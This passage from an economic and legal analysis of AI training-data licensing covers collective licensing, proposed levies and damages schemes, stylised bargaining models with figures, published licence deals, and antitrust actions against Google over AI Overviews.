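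The last remedy Singh and Scott Morton consider is for a court or regulator to set the rates itself. It could use one rate for all publishers or different rates for different kinds of content, either permanently or until other remedies take effect. This would protect small publishers and make holding out pointless. They worry that rates would go out of date quickly and that judges would lack expertise, so they recommend a specialised court that could learn the market over several years. They admit that such a court might become entrenched, but consider the alternatives equally risky. A rate that every publisher must accept would be much like a statutory licence, but publishers would keep their right to refuse if they could decline the rate.

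### Whether enough owners would join

Samuelson is the best-known sceptic of collective licensing for training. In RightsTech's *Copyright and AI* (2024), she said that Congress would probably have to create such a system and that her greatest doubts were about its feasibility. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) summarises her 2026 PNAS paper as finding that large publishers may well negotiate licences, but that individual authors face such high transaction costs that collective licensing is infeasible without some intervention. Her objection is therefore stronger against purely voluntary schemes than against those that the law extends to non-members.

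Outside music, the United States has few collecting societies of any size. Samuelson thinks it unlikely that the Copyright Clearance Center and similar bodies hold enough rights to license training at the scale developers need. Developers also want the files, which the societies do not hold, so they go to publishers. She also doubts that anyone can tell how much each work adds to a general-purpose model, and expects that transaction costs "would likely swamp payouts".

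Licensing works whose owners have not asked to be included has proved difficult before. When authors and publishers sued Google for scanning library books, the parties proposed a settlement that would have worked much like an extended collective licence. Google would have paid $60 for each book and sold subscriptions to the whole collection, with 63 per cent of the revenue going to a registry for rightsholders. Owners could have opted out. The court refused to approve the settlement. The US Copyright Office later suggested a collective licence with the same aim, and most responses were negative.

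Sag has argued that single works are worth almost nothing to a large model. He thinks a society like ASCAP would fail because it could not trace which works a model had used. No one can count how often a model draws on a blog post the way ASCAP counts broadcasts of a song. He adds in ProMarket that not every generative model needs the trillions of words that the largest ones train on. The objection is therefore weaker for a music or image generator, which can do without most of the web.

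Gervais and Finlay (2026) reply in *Collective Management* that collecting societies are uniquely equipped to help creators earn money from their rights. Gervais told the Copyright Office that small users could not be expected to find every owner, and a society spares them the search. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells such licences, published the paper. Malone and Pasquale, in Tech Policy Press, suggest that clearinghouses or competing brokers bargain for creators. Competition among brokers has the same effect as Singh and Scott Morton's cap, and lets authors switch if a broker takes too large a cut. Websites already have such a body. Really Simple Licensing lets a publisher state its prices in the file that instructs crawlers, and its collective negotiates terms and collects royalties for members, according to Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*.

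In the article market, joint bargaining is worthwhile even if the society is fairly expensive to run. If each article costs 6 to clear, the loss is 351 when an association and a developer agree on a package, the same as with competing developers, compared with 712 under a single buyer. If each costs 30, which is closer to Samuelson's picture of the open web, joint bargaining only reduces the loss from 1,800 to 1,575, so most of the loss is the cost of clearance.

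Large owners may still prefer their own deals. A society without them has a less valuable catalogue, and a developer that has already licensed the main newspapers will pay less for the rest. But their absence limits the society's ability to act as a cartel, and their contracts, if published, would give it prices to cite. Samuelson also warns that a duty to license could become a barrier to entry. The largest AI companies might welcome a fee they can afford and start-ups cannot, which would leave fewer buyers for creators to bargain with.

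American law may determine what a collecting society can charge AI developers for. In the 1990s an appeals court ruled that Texaco's scientists could not freely photocopy journal articles, partly because the Copyright Clearance Center had made it easy to buy a licence. On that reasoning, a working collective licence for training would weaken developers' fair-use defence. But the judges in both the Anthropic and Meta cases rejected the idea that authors are entitled to control a market for training licences. If higher courts agree with them, a society could still charge for files, new work and grounding, but its members would have no general right to payment for training on lawfully obtained copies.

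## Training without permission, with creators paid by levy, fund or damages

On 1 September 2026 the Trump administration filed a brief supporting OpenAI against the New York Times and other newspapers, arguing that training AI on copyrighted material is generally fair use and so needs no licence. According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), this was apparently the government's first intervention in the training cases, though a brief only advises the court.

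The economic case for free training is strongest for works that already exist, since any fee may shut out a developer like the start-up that valued each article at only 10. But licence fees also help pay for new works. Some supporters of free training would raise that money another way, while others think creators have enough protection if copyright still applies to what a model produces.

### The case for a broad exception

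Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, defends the EU's current text and data mining exception, with its opt-out. He wrote the brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, with funding from Meta. He argues that talk of "balance" hides a trade-off, because easier access to training data means less income for its owners. He estimates that an unrestricted exception would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035, and that the opt-out preserves €942 billion of this compared with a system in which developers must ask first. Letting owners refuse forgoes the remaining €258 billion.

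If AI developers had to ask permission first, so many owners could refuse that data would go unused, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. Biga adds that European developers have invested on the basis of the current rules, and that firms could move to countries with looser ones. He also fears that mandatory fees while the technology is new would stop AI firms from becoming profitable and so deprive creators of revenue later.

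His GDP figures depend on the assumption that a licensing requirement would slow AI development substantially. Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation* (2026), which Google and the trade association CCIA Europe commissioned, also estimates €1.2 trillion a year, but for the current opt-out rule. It ties only €600 billion of that to text and data mining. Both studies had industry funding. Neither total is evidence against paying creators through a fund, provided that access stays free. The worry about early fees is also weaker if the fee is a percentage of revenue, because a firm with no sales would owe nothing.

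Biga points out that copyright would still apply to what a model produces. *Promote the Progress Legalize Learning* (2025), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, states the rule as "regulate outputs, not inputs". But this rule would cover a model that reproduces a passage, not one that answers a reader's question in different words, so the publisher that expected to lose 15 in subscriptions would have no claim. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the judge in the Meta case wrote at length that authors might well succeed if they proved that AI-generated substitutes had diluted their market.

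Free training could also reduce buyer power. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) argues that licensing at the prices developers now pay would be too expensive for most would-be competitors. If free access to old works let a second developer enter the article market, the loss on new articles would fall from 400 to 144. CCIA (2026) wants to keep the exception, have developers honour opt-outs that owners put in the files that instruct crawlers, and let voluntary data deals develop. But an exception alone does not reduce the power of a single buyer of newly commissioned articles, who would still buy only 40.

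### What triggers payment

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argues that the current rules do not suit European firms. In a March 2026 Financial Times article, which The Living Library excerpts, he called the opt-out "unworkable in practice" and said that legal uncertainty was discouraging investment. He proposes a levy on the revenue of every commercial provider, including foreign companies, that places AI models on the European market or puts them into service there (Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026)).

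Under Mistral's proposal, providers would owe the levy for selling AI in Europe, and the amount would not depend on how many works they copied or whether they harmed anyone. In return, they would be protected from liability for training on material accessible online. AFP reported that the money would go to a central European fund for "new content creation" and the cultural sectors. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* puts the levy at 1 to 1.5 per cent of revenue and says it would complement direct licensing deals, but Torregano (2026), in *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture*, puts it at 3 to 5 per cent.

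The think tank Open Future consulted Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs before publishing a more detailed scheme, *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), on 10 November. Under the scheme, a company that commercially supplies access on the EU market to a model trained on publicly available content pays a percentage of its EU revenue from that access, wherever it is based and wherever it trained the model. Owners can no longer opt their publicly available works out of training. Research is exempt, and so is releasing a model under an open-source licence, until somebody supplies that model commercially.

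Basing payment on EU revenue avoids the problem with India's plan, under which several countries could each charge a royalty on the same global sales. It also means a company gains nothing by moving its training abroad, which answers Biga's point about relocation. The scheme excludes paywalled material and grounding, so publishers could go on selling licences for both.

A voluntary scheme would struggle to raise this money. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that uses only licensed material, has in effect recreated a levy by contract, according to Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*. But a contract cannot force anyone to take part, and the large commercial developers whose revenue would make the system worth running would not join.

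The economist Joshua Gans would instead have AI developers pay for the harm they cause. Gans (2024) set out the theory in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which the Journal of Law and Economics published in 2026, and returned to it that October in an essay called "Permission to Learn". As Brinsa (2026) describes the proposal in *Involuntary Credit*, developers could train on any work without asking. Statutory damages, the fixed sums that American courts can award without proof of loss, would no longer apply to training copies. Once a model was in use, creators whose losses exceeded a threshold could recover their lost profits, the difference between what they would have earned without the AI and what they actually earn.

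A developer that trained on a million books without reducing anyone's sales would owe nothing. In the 2024 model, creators whose losses fall below the threshold get nothing, and those whose losses reach it are compensated for the whole loss. Gans limits the idea to AI models trained on so much material that negotiation is impractical. In *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, Gans prefers ordinary copyright for models trained on a small body of identifiable work.

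### A lump sum and a subsidy

In the first section, a flat 1,000 taken from the single buyer put the authors back at 1,800 but left the number of articles at 40. Suppose the government instead pays authors a subsidy of s for each new article they sell. The author of the Qth article then needs only Q − s from the developer. The developer's bill becomes Q × (Q − s), and its marginal outlay falls from 2Q to 2Q − s. Setting this equal to 120 − Q, the value of another article, gives

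Q = 40 + s/3, at a price of 40 − 2s/3.

For every 3 the government spends per article, the developer gains 2 through a lower price and the author receives 1. Restoring all 60 articles requires a subsidy of 60 per article. The developer then pays nothing and the government pays 3,600 in total.

| Payment | Articles | Developer's price | Authors' gain | Developer's gain | Net cost to government | Value lost |
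|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 800 | 2,400 | 0 | 400 |
| Lump sum of 1,000, taxed from developer | 40 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 0 | 400 |
| Subsidy of 30 per article | 50 | 20 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 1,500 | 100 |
| Subsidy of 60 per article | 60 | 0 | 1,800 | 5,400 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Subsidy of 60, with a two-thirds tax on developer's profit | 60 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |

On its own, the subsidy of 60 per article would more than double the buyer's gain, which makes it a strange remedy for buyer power. A tax of two thirds on the developer's profit of 5,400 recovers the 3,600 that the subsidy costs. The developer still does best by taking all 60 articles, because it keeps a third of whatever profit it makes, and both sides end up with what they would have had under competition. Transfers can therefore bring back missing works if an author gets them only by producing something new,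 as with the royalty pool that paid only for new articles. The textbook claim that they cannot is true of lump sums.

Small levies add little new work in this market. If the developer's revenue equals the 4,000 that its 40 articles are worth, a levy of 1.5 per cent raises 60. Spent entirely on new work, that is 1.50 per article, enough to add half an article at most. A levy of 5 per cent raises 200 and adds fewer than two articles. Real revenue also reflects chips and engineering, so a given rate could raise more in practice. But in Peukert's analysis, restoring the flow of new works took a royalty of about half of AI firms' sales. AI revenue has since grown quickly, which should reduce the share required, though perhaps not to 1.5 per cent.

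### The cost of raising the money from income tax

A government could pay the subsidy from general taxation without charging AI developers. That may be expensive if employers have buyer power too. Berger, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Monopsony Amplifies Distortions from Progressive Taxes*, studied an income tax that takes a larger share as pay rises. Their measure of progressivity, τ, is zero when everyone pays the same rate. If τ is 0.2, a 10 per cent pay cut reduces take-home pay by only about 8 per cent, because the worker's tax falls as well. Fewer workers leave than would under a flat tax, so the employer loses less by cutting pay.

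In their model, the labour supply elasticity that a firm faces falls from η to η(1 − τ), where τ measures how progressive the tax is. If η is 5, workers receive 83 per cent of what they add under a flat tax and 80 per cent when τ is 0.2. Progressive taxes also make the higher pay at productive firms less attractive to workers, so too many people work at less productive firms. Raising τ from 0.10 to 0.20, a range that covers various estimates for the United States, lowers output by 2 per cent.

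Berger and colleagues deliberately left out the benefits of progressive taxes. The workers in their model are all alike and face no risk, so the taxes cannot redistribute income or insure anyone. The loss they find is large enough to matter when weighed against those benefits. In one illustration, a tax change that raises welfare by 1 per cent in a standard calculation also reduces output by 1 per cent.

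The same effect could appear in creators' fees. Under a progressive income tax, a fee cut reduces an author's after-tax income by less than the full cut, which makes it easier for a dominant developer to offer lower fees. Taxing the developer's profit avoids this problem, although profits can move abroad, as Hummel's extensions showed. A levy on AI revenue also avoids it, but users will pay part of the levy through higher prices.

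### Which payments depend on new work

| Proposal | What triggers payment | Does a creator have to make something new? |
|---|---|---|
| Exception with opt-out | Nothing | No payment |
| Mistral's levy | Selling AI models or services in Europe | For grants to new content, yes; for other support, not necessarily |
| Levy on access to models trained on public content | Commercial supply of that access in the EU | Depends on how collecting societies share the money |
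| Damages for lost profits | A loss above the threshold | Yes, if a claim requires a work that the author actually made |

Mistral's fund comes closest to a subsidy, because Mensch wants it to invest in new content. A grant paid only if a publisher commissions an article can affect whether that article appears, while general support for the cultural sectors may fund work that would have been produced anyway.

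Open Future would pay most of the money through collecting societies. Creators could not sign away their right to payment, and authors and performers would be guaranteed a share. If the societies base payments on works already published, the money is a lump sum and does not change the number of articles. It can still encourage new work if authors expect that work to earn them payments in later years, as with the two-year pool.

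A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media. The idea comes from the earlier paper behind the scheme, Keller's *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025), which focused less on individual creators than on the concentration of control over knowledge. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* criticises India's plan because it would pay only registered rightsholders and ignore openly shared knowledge. Funding for such bodies needs to be judged differently from payments for articles. Volunteers on a site like Wikipedia do not write for a fee, so a higher payment per article may achieve little, but the site still has to pay for servers and staff. Public broadcasters commission new programmes and could expand with a larger grant.

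In Gans's model, damages can support new work if creators expect to receive them. A creator chooses the quality of her work, x, at a cost of x²/2. AI lets some readers obtain the content without buying it, with probability ρ, so her income falls from x/4 to (1 − ρ)x/4 and her most profitable quality falls from 1/4 to (1 − ρ)/4. If she knows that the AI provider will make up the loss, she chooses 1/4 again, while the provider trains on everything.

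When nobody pays for training, whether the loss of quality outweighs the benefit to AI depends on γ, which measures how much better works reduce the cost of improving a model. Free training without compensation beats full copyright if

γ > ρ²/(2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the average across creators. If AI replaces 20 per cent of purchases, γ need only exceed 0.025, but at 50 per cent it must exceed 0.25. Compensating every loss does better than either rule, provided that the AI company can afford it.

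Even full compensation leaves quality at no more than half the efficient level of (2 + γ)/4. Damages restore what creators earned before AI, but they do not pay creators for the value to readers that they were never paid for, or for what their work contributes to the model.

Damages that replace authors' lost income from readers can still leave too few articles. In the article market, suppose readers would pay 30 per article without AI, so authors write 30 articles. If AI answers reduce the price to 20, authors write 20, and damages of 10 per article bring the number back to 30. But if articles are still worth 30 each to readers and 120 − Q to the developer, where Q is the number of articles, the efficient number is 75. The developer would have to commission the other 45.

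A law that compensated creators for "lost profits" could remove their incentive to write, depending on its wording. Take an author whose article costs 15 to write and would have earned her a profit of 15 without AI. If she writes it, she makes a profit of 5 and claims 10. If she doesn't, she makes nothing and, on a literal reading of "lost profits", could claim 15. She ends up with 15 either way, so the payment is a lump sum that gives her no reason to write. The model avoids this because damages rise with the quality of the work she produces. A statute would have to do the same by requiring a work for each claim.

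### Proving a loss

The best-known American case suggests that creators would struggle to prove harm. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) reports that the writers who sued Meta failed to prove that AI output competed with sales of their books. Brinsa imagines a novelist who suspects that AI has cut her income but, without the royalties she lost, cannot afford the expert she needs to prove it. Gans's model leaves out such costs because it assumes that everyone learns how much each creator was harmed after the AI model launches.

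Even modest costs of proving a loss would undo much of the scheme. If proving the loss of 10 costs an author 8, she keeps 2 and authors write 22 articles. If it costs more than 10, nobody claims and they write 20. Gans concedes that smaller creators may struggle, but argues that what matters is whether courts could identify the worst cases. A group claim would spread the cost. Authors obtained $1.5 billion from Anthropic through one, with final approval in July 2026, but their claim concerned pirated books and they could seek statutory damages without proving lost sales. Gans's proposal would remove that option for training copies.

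Setting a minimum loss that authors must suffer before they can claim damages saves the cost of handling small claims, but it lets developers avoid paying by keeping losses just below the threshold. If the threshold is one third of income, an author who loses 10 of her 30 recovers the full 10. A developer that limits the loss to 9 pays nothing, and authors write 21 articles. In Gans's model, welfare rises as the threshold falls, so only the cost of handling claims justifies a high one. A low threshold entitles more authors to damages, but the claims it adds are the least worth pursuing.

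The provider must also be able to pay damages. In the formulas Gans uses, expected damages never exceed 1/16, while AI profits are at least 1/2. That margin exists because a single AI company charges users everything its product is worth to them. In Peukert's model, AI firms compete almost perfectly and keep little profit, which would leave much less money for claims. The competition that raises the price of new work therefore also makes damages harder to collect.

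Brinsa also objects that if a court excuses training and Congress then does nothing, creators will lose their claim and get no compensation. Gans accepts that his mechanism would need legislation, but he has also filed a brief in the newspapers' and authors' litigation against OpenAI, and OpenAI quoted the brief among 20 filings in support of fair use. Gans also offers his approach as a way to measure market harm in a fair use analysis, so a court might adopt part of his reasoning without legislation. That would not entitle creators to lost profits where training was lawful.

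### Who controls the fund

A levy spares creators from having to prove harm, but somebody has to choose who gets the money. Letting fund managers choose could cost less than a fixed subsidy. Paying 60 to every author costs 3,600, and most of it goes to the 40 who would have written anyway. If fund managers could identify the 20 others and pay each exactly what the article costs to write, they would spend 1,000.

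However, with 20 new articles freely available for training, another is worth less to the developer, so it buys only 33 from the remaining authors, at a price of 33. About 53 articles appear in total and the loss falls to about 180, a good result for spending of 1,000. But the combined gain of the authors outside the fund falls from 800 to about 560. A fund for new content can increase output while making the dominant buyer's prices worse, which may be one reason to combine it with collective bargaining. Fund managers would also need information about authors' costs that nobody has, and choosing which newspapers to support would give them influence over the press.

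Rightsholders disagree about whether to accept payment in place of consent. Torregano reports that Sacem, the French music collecting society, cautiously welcomed Mistral's idea, whereas producers wanted voluntary licences. The European Writers' Council wants the EU to remove the mining exception, let authors negotiate their own licences and not impose a mandatory scheme. For FSE, the federation of European screenwriters, consent is above all "the right to say no". A levy that protects developers from liability takes away that right, however much creators are paid.

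Open Future replies that owners would keep control because they could put works behind a paywall and license them. Newspapers can do this more easily than an illustrator who needs clients to see her portfolio. A paywall also doesn't help once someone else has copied the work onto an open page. Mensch argues for the levy on the grounds that copyrighted works "continue to spread uncontrollably online", which suggests that many owners could not keep their works out of the scheme. Gans suggests that an opt-out might preserve authors' wishes, as YouTube's rights management system did. But developers would have to trace each work, and that difficulty led him to propose damages instead of licences.

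## Whether developers can push licence prices down

Joint bargaining, a legal rate and a levy would all help creators most if developers are now holding licence prices down. Low prices alone don't prove this, because competing buyers might also pay little for a work that adds almost nothing to a model or that another work could replace.

### Who buys

Jia and colleagues gathered 73 transactions dated 2016 to 2025. The 16 amounts they could find total $677.3 million, counting each range at its lower end and each annual fee once.

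| Type of work | Transactions | Total of known amounts | Largest known amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 26 | $292 million | News Corp, $250 million over five years |
| Images | 16 | $106 million | Shutterstock, $25–50 million from each of four buyers |
| Academic works and books | 15 | $119 million | Taylor & Francis, $65 million; Wiley, $44 million |
| Users' posts, code and other contributions | 14 | $87.5 million | Reddit, $60 million a year |
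| Health records and audio | 2 | $72.8 million | Tempus, $72.8 million |

News Corp's contract makes up 37 per cent of the money. Four of the entries are lawsuits, such as the New York Times' case against OpenAI, rather than sales. Jia and colleagues warn that the list leans towards large, American and English-language deals because the parties keep many contracts private.

Buying is much more concentrated for news than for images. Excluding lawsuits, OpenAI made 16 of the 24 news deals, and no other buyer made more than one. If each deal counts equally, the Herfindahl index is about 0.46, close to the 0.5 that two equal buyers would give. For images, no buyer made more than two of the 15 deals, and the index is about 0.08, roughly what twelve equal buyers would give. These figures are rough because they count contracts rather than dollars, and a single entry for the AI search company ProRata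 covers more than 500 news publishers. Still, concerns about buyer power in news may not apply to photographs.

### News, books and posts

A large news archive seems to earn tens of millions of dollars a year. News Corp receives about $50 million a year from OpenAI, and the New York Times reportedly gets $20 million to $25 million a year from Amazon. Most such contracts pay a flat fee. Only six of the 73 transactions mention sharing revenue with the works' creators, and the amount is public for only one of those, in which HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 a book.

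The people who write posts do worse. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it to its volunteer writers. This reflects Reddit's power over its users more than developers' power over Reddit. The volunteers would go unpaid even if developers had no buyer power, because Reddit's terms of service let it keep the money.

The best-known price for a book comes from Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors, which was for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books before lawyers' fees. But the settlement covered pirated copies and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so the sum reflects what Anthropic might have lost at trial. HarperCollins agreed a higher price without a lawsuit, $5,000 per title, which it split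 with its authors. Neither figure shows what several developers bidding for the same book would have paid.

### Pictures

Shutterstock, a stock-photo library, sold licences to at least seven developers: Amazon, Apple, Google, LG, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Four of them paid between $25 million and $50 million each in 2024. Since the licences were not exclusive, Shutterstock could refuse a low offer from one buyer and lose only that sale.

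Prices per picture are still very low. Freepik, a smaller library, received about $6 million for most of its 200 million images, and its chief executive put the price at two to four cents each. At three cents, a photographer with 50,000 pictures would bring in $1,500 before the library took its share. Prices are probably low because stock pictures of the same subject are easy to substitute for one another, and each adds little to a model trained on hundreds of millions. A shortage of bidders is an unlikely explanation with this many buyers.

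Some developers don't need to find a seller because they can train on work already uploaded to their own platforms. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator on pictures contributors had uploaded to Adobe Stock, and Pinterest trains on its users' images. For contributors who object, the main alternative is to leave a site that also brings them customers.

### Code

Public code has hardly any price. Programmers publish much of it under open-source licences, which allow anyone to copy it on conditions such as naming the author. Microsoft bought GitHub, the largest host of such code, in 2018. Jia and colleagues list OpenAI's use of GitHub's code as a 2018 transaction for an unknown sum, now the subject of a lawsuit. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so any payment between them is a poor guide to what an independent host would charge. Google and OpenAI have both signed deals with Stack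 Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, for undisclosed amounts.

A zero price for open-source code is not in itself a sign of buyer power, since programmers gave the code away before anyone wanted it for training. They may have a complaint about the licence conditions, which are hard to meet when a model reproduces a few lines without naming the programmer.

A better test is whether a platform's owner gives itself terms it would not give a rival. Singh and Scott Morton report that creators on YouTube, which Google owns, can stop other companies from training on their videos but cannot stop Google.

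### The Open Markets Institute's map

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, mapped the whole market in 2026. Its researchers, Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya, drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups. They divide the market into a few large deals between developers and well-known publishers, a middle layer of marketplaces and other intermediaries, and an unpaid majority. Radsch's *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026) places local newspapers, regional broadcasters and most publishers working in languages other than English in that majority. The intermediaries have grown from a handful of start-ups to more than a dozen companies since 2024.

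Even publishers with deals have lost some of the benefit they hoped for. Readers used to click through from AI answers to these publishers' sites far more often than to other publishers' sites. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, and click-through rates from AI systems had fallen sixfold. Radsch says the large companies are now on both sides of the market, since Google and Microsoft reduce publishers' traffic and also run or build the systems through which publishers might earn money instead.

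The Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* reports that the share of AI bots bypassing websites' requests to stay out rose from 3.3 to 12.9 per cent in six months. A developer that can take a page despite such a request has little reason to pay for it, even in a market with many developers.

The interviews were with sellers and intermediaries, not with the developers who decided what to offer. They are good evidence that many publishers have no deal, but they cannot show whether a given publisher has no deal because a dominant buyer refused to pay or because no developer thought its pages worth the trouble of a contract.

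### Google's terms for appearing in search

The clearest allegation of buyer power is Singh and Scott Morton's claim that Google includes publishers in its search results only if they let it use their articles for AI.

The old arrangement between publishers and Google can be seen as a barter. Publishers let Google copy their pages into its search index, and Google sent them readers, whom they could show adverts or sign up as subscribers. Google now also uses the pages to train AI models and ground their answers, and it sends fewer readers back. A court found in 2024 that Google had held over 80 per cent of the general search market since at least 2009, so publishers cannot expect similar traffic from another search engine.

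In 2023 Google introduced Google-Extended, an instruction that publishers could add to the file that guides crawlers to block Google's AI. Google said that using it would not affect a site's place in search. The Reuters Institute found that 79 per cent of leading American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers but only 36 per cent used the instruction to block Google's AI. Many publishers seem to have feared that they would lose readers if they refused. OpenAI's greater prominence and the earlier release of its crawler may explain part of the gap.

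Testimony in the government's search case later showed that AI Overviews drew on articles from publishers who had opted out. Google read the opt-out as covering only products of its DeepMind laboratory, and AI Overviews belonged to the search division. According to Google's internal documents, honouring every opt-out would have removed about 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in one training collection. Google had also considered letting publishers stay in search while refusing either training or grounding (the use of their articles to inform AI answers). It chose none of these options and decided to update its policy without an announcement.

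The gap between OpenAI's and Google's news deals is better evidence of buyer power than any low price. Both companies want many of the same articles, under the same copyright law and with the same substitutes available. Yet in the list by Jia and colleagues, OpenAI signed 16 news deals and Google signed one, with the Associated Press. Google's dominance in search is the obvious difference between the two companies, but OpenAI also had no search index of its own to draw on and faced more lawsuits from publishers.

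The harm is harder to measure. The Pew Research Center found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits without one. The two groups of searches may differ, since summaries are more likely to appear for questions that need no further reading. Digital Content Next, a publishers' association, found a median fall of 10 per cent in its members' traffic from Google over a year. Google says that total clicks have been fairly stable.

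Singh and Scott Morton also cite a sceptic, Ethan Smith, who found that AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 35 per cent but appeared in only about 30 per cent of searches. This implies an overall fall of roughly 10 per cent, the same as the publishers' median. But Smith adds that in 80 per cent of cases Google had already been showing an extract that answered the question, which had also reduced clicks, so some of the fall may predate AI.

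### What the courts have decided

American publishers have lost all three of the main cases so far, which they brought before Amit Mehta, the judge who had found in 2024 that Google was a search monopolist.

The owners of local newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi sued first, in 2023. Judge Mehta dismissed their case on 20 March 2026. He held that they lacked standing and had not plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Publishers’ AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google* (2026) reported that he also found they had not shown search and AI Overviews to be separate products. Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another, so American law requires a tying claim to involve two separate products.

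Chegg, an online education company, sued in February 2025. As ThePrint explained, it relied on a rule against selling a customer one product only if the customer gives the supplier another. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued that September. Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026. Bryant (2026), in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*, quotes his main reason, that publishers had only an expectation of traffic and "an expectation is not an agreement". Mehta again found no separate products and thought the market that Google was accused of trying to monopolise was too vaguely defined, according to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*. The judge did not consider the state-law claims.

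Singh and Scott Morton had anticipated the point about separate products by looking at what publishers supply. A publisher can sell an article for training without selling it for search, and many have done so to OpenAI, Amazon and others. Google built its index for years without training AI on it. Singh and Scott Morton also argue that harm to suppliers is enough for a monopsony claim, citing an appeals court that said so in a case about a telephone company buying sites for pay phones. On this view, benefits to Google's users do not excuse what it does to publishers.

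The dismissals provide little evidence about prices because Mehta ruled before any trial, so nobody had to prove or disprove that Google pays less than a competitive buyer would. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the pressure on publishers but said that antitrust law was no substitute for legislation on the economic effects of new technology. Google has begun a pilot that pays roughly 100 publishers for their contributions to its AI products. The government's search case is on appeal, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

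### Investigations outside the United States

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. European law also forbids dominant companies from imposing unfair prices or conditions, so the Commission may not need to prove a tie. Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, and French daily newspapers soon complained to the national competition authority (Euronews, *Google AI summaries*, 2026). They want the authority to make Google pay (Stanciuc, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, 2026).

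On 29 October five French trade bodies, representing magazines, specialist titles and independent news sites, among others, also complained to the Commission. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that their public statement contains no traffic figures and that they have not published the complaint. The Commission's investigation, which was still open when they complained, could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10 per cent of Google's worldwide revenue.

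Britain has gone further, with its competition regulator ordering Google in June 2026 to let publishers restrict the use of their content. Google announced an opt-out from its AI search features the same month, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). The Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with answers due on 28 August. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests that the replies may decide whether the Commission accepts the opt-out as sufficient. Japan's Fair Trade Commission said in December 2025 that it would study how AI search services use news, and Brazil's competition authority opened an inquiry into Google's use of news content in 2019.

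If the opt-out works, it weakens the allegation. If Google still pays nothing to publishers that can safely refuse, the more likely explanation is that it does not need their articles.

### The case that buyer power is not the cause

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Big Steal* (2024) that courts and lawmakers have spent two decades weakening intellectual property, to the benefit of large platforms and at the expense of creators and firms that rely on licensing. On that view, an owner who cannot stop a developer from copying will get a poor price however many buyers there are, so lawmakers should make the right enforceable and leave the price to the parties.

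Much of the evidence above fits this account. Shutterstock found seven buyers without a regulator's help, and Anthropic paid authors after a court ruled against its use of pirated books. The Google case fits less well, because a publisher with a valid copyright may still be afraid to use it when refusing would mean losing search traffic.

The International Center for Law & Economics, whose economists are sceptical of much recent antitrust enforcement, has urged caution about monopsony claims in labour markets. A firm may spend less on an input because it has found a way to use less of it, and a court that looks only at the lower price will mistake this efficiency for buyer power. For licences, the equivalent test is whether developers also buy less than competing buyers would. This is the right test for deadweight loss, but it would not detect a developer that bargains with each owner separately,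 takes most of the gain and licenses every work it wants. In that case, buyer power shifts gains from owners to the developer without causing deadweight loss.

A new product can hurt its suppliers even if its maker has no buyer power. If people read a summary instead of opening the article, the article is worth less to its publisher, much as newspapers' classified advertisements lost value once free listing sites existed. A regulator has to judge whether Google would have had to pay for the article if it could not threaten the publisher's place in search.

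### One buyer, two or five

The oligopsony model from the first section shows how much difference the number of buyers can make when developers commission articles for their exclusive use. If there are n equal developers, one that buys another article raises the price by 1 for everybody, but it pays the increase only on its own share, Q/n. It therefore buys until

120 − Q = Q + Q/n, which gives Q = 120n/(2n + 1).

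One developer buys 40 licences, two buy 48 in total and five buy about 55, while the efficient number is 60. In each case the price equals the number of licences bought, so it rises from 40 with one developer to about 55 with five. Going from one developer to five reduces the lost value from 400 to about 30. The income developers take from authors falls more slowly, from 800 to about 300.

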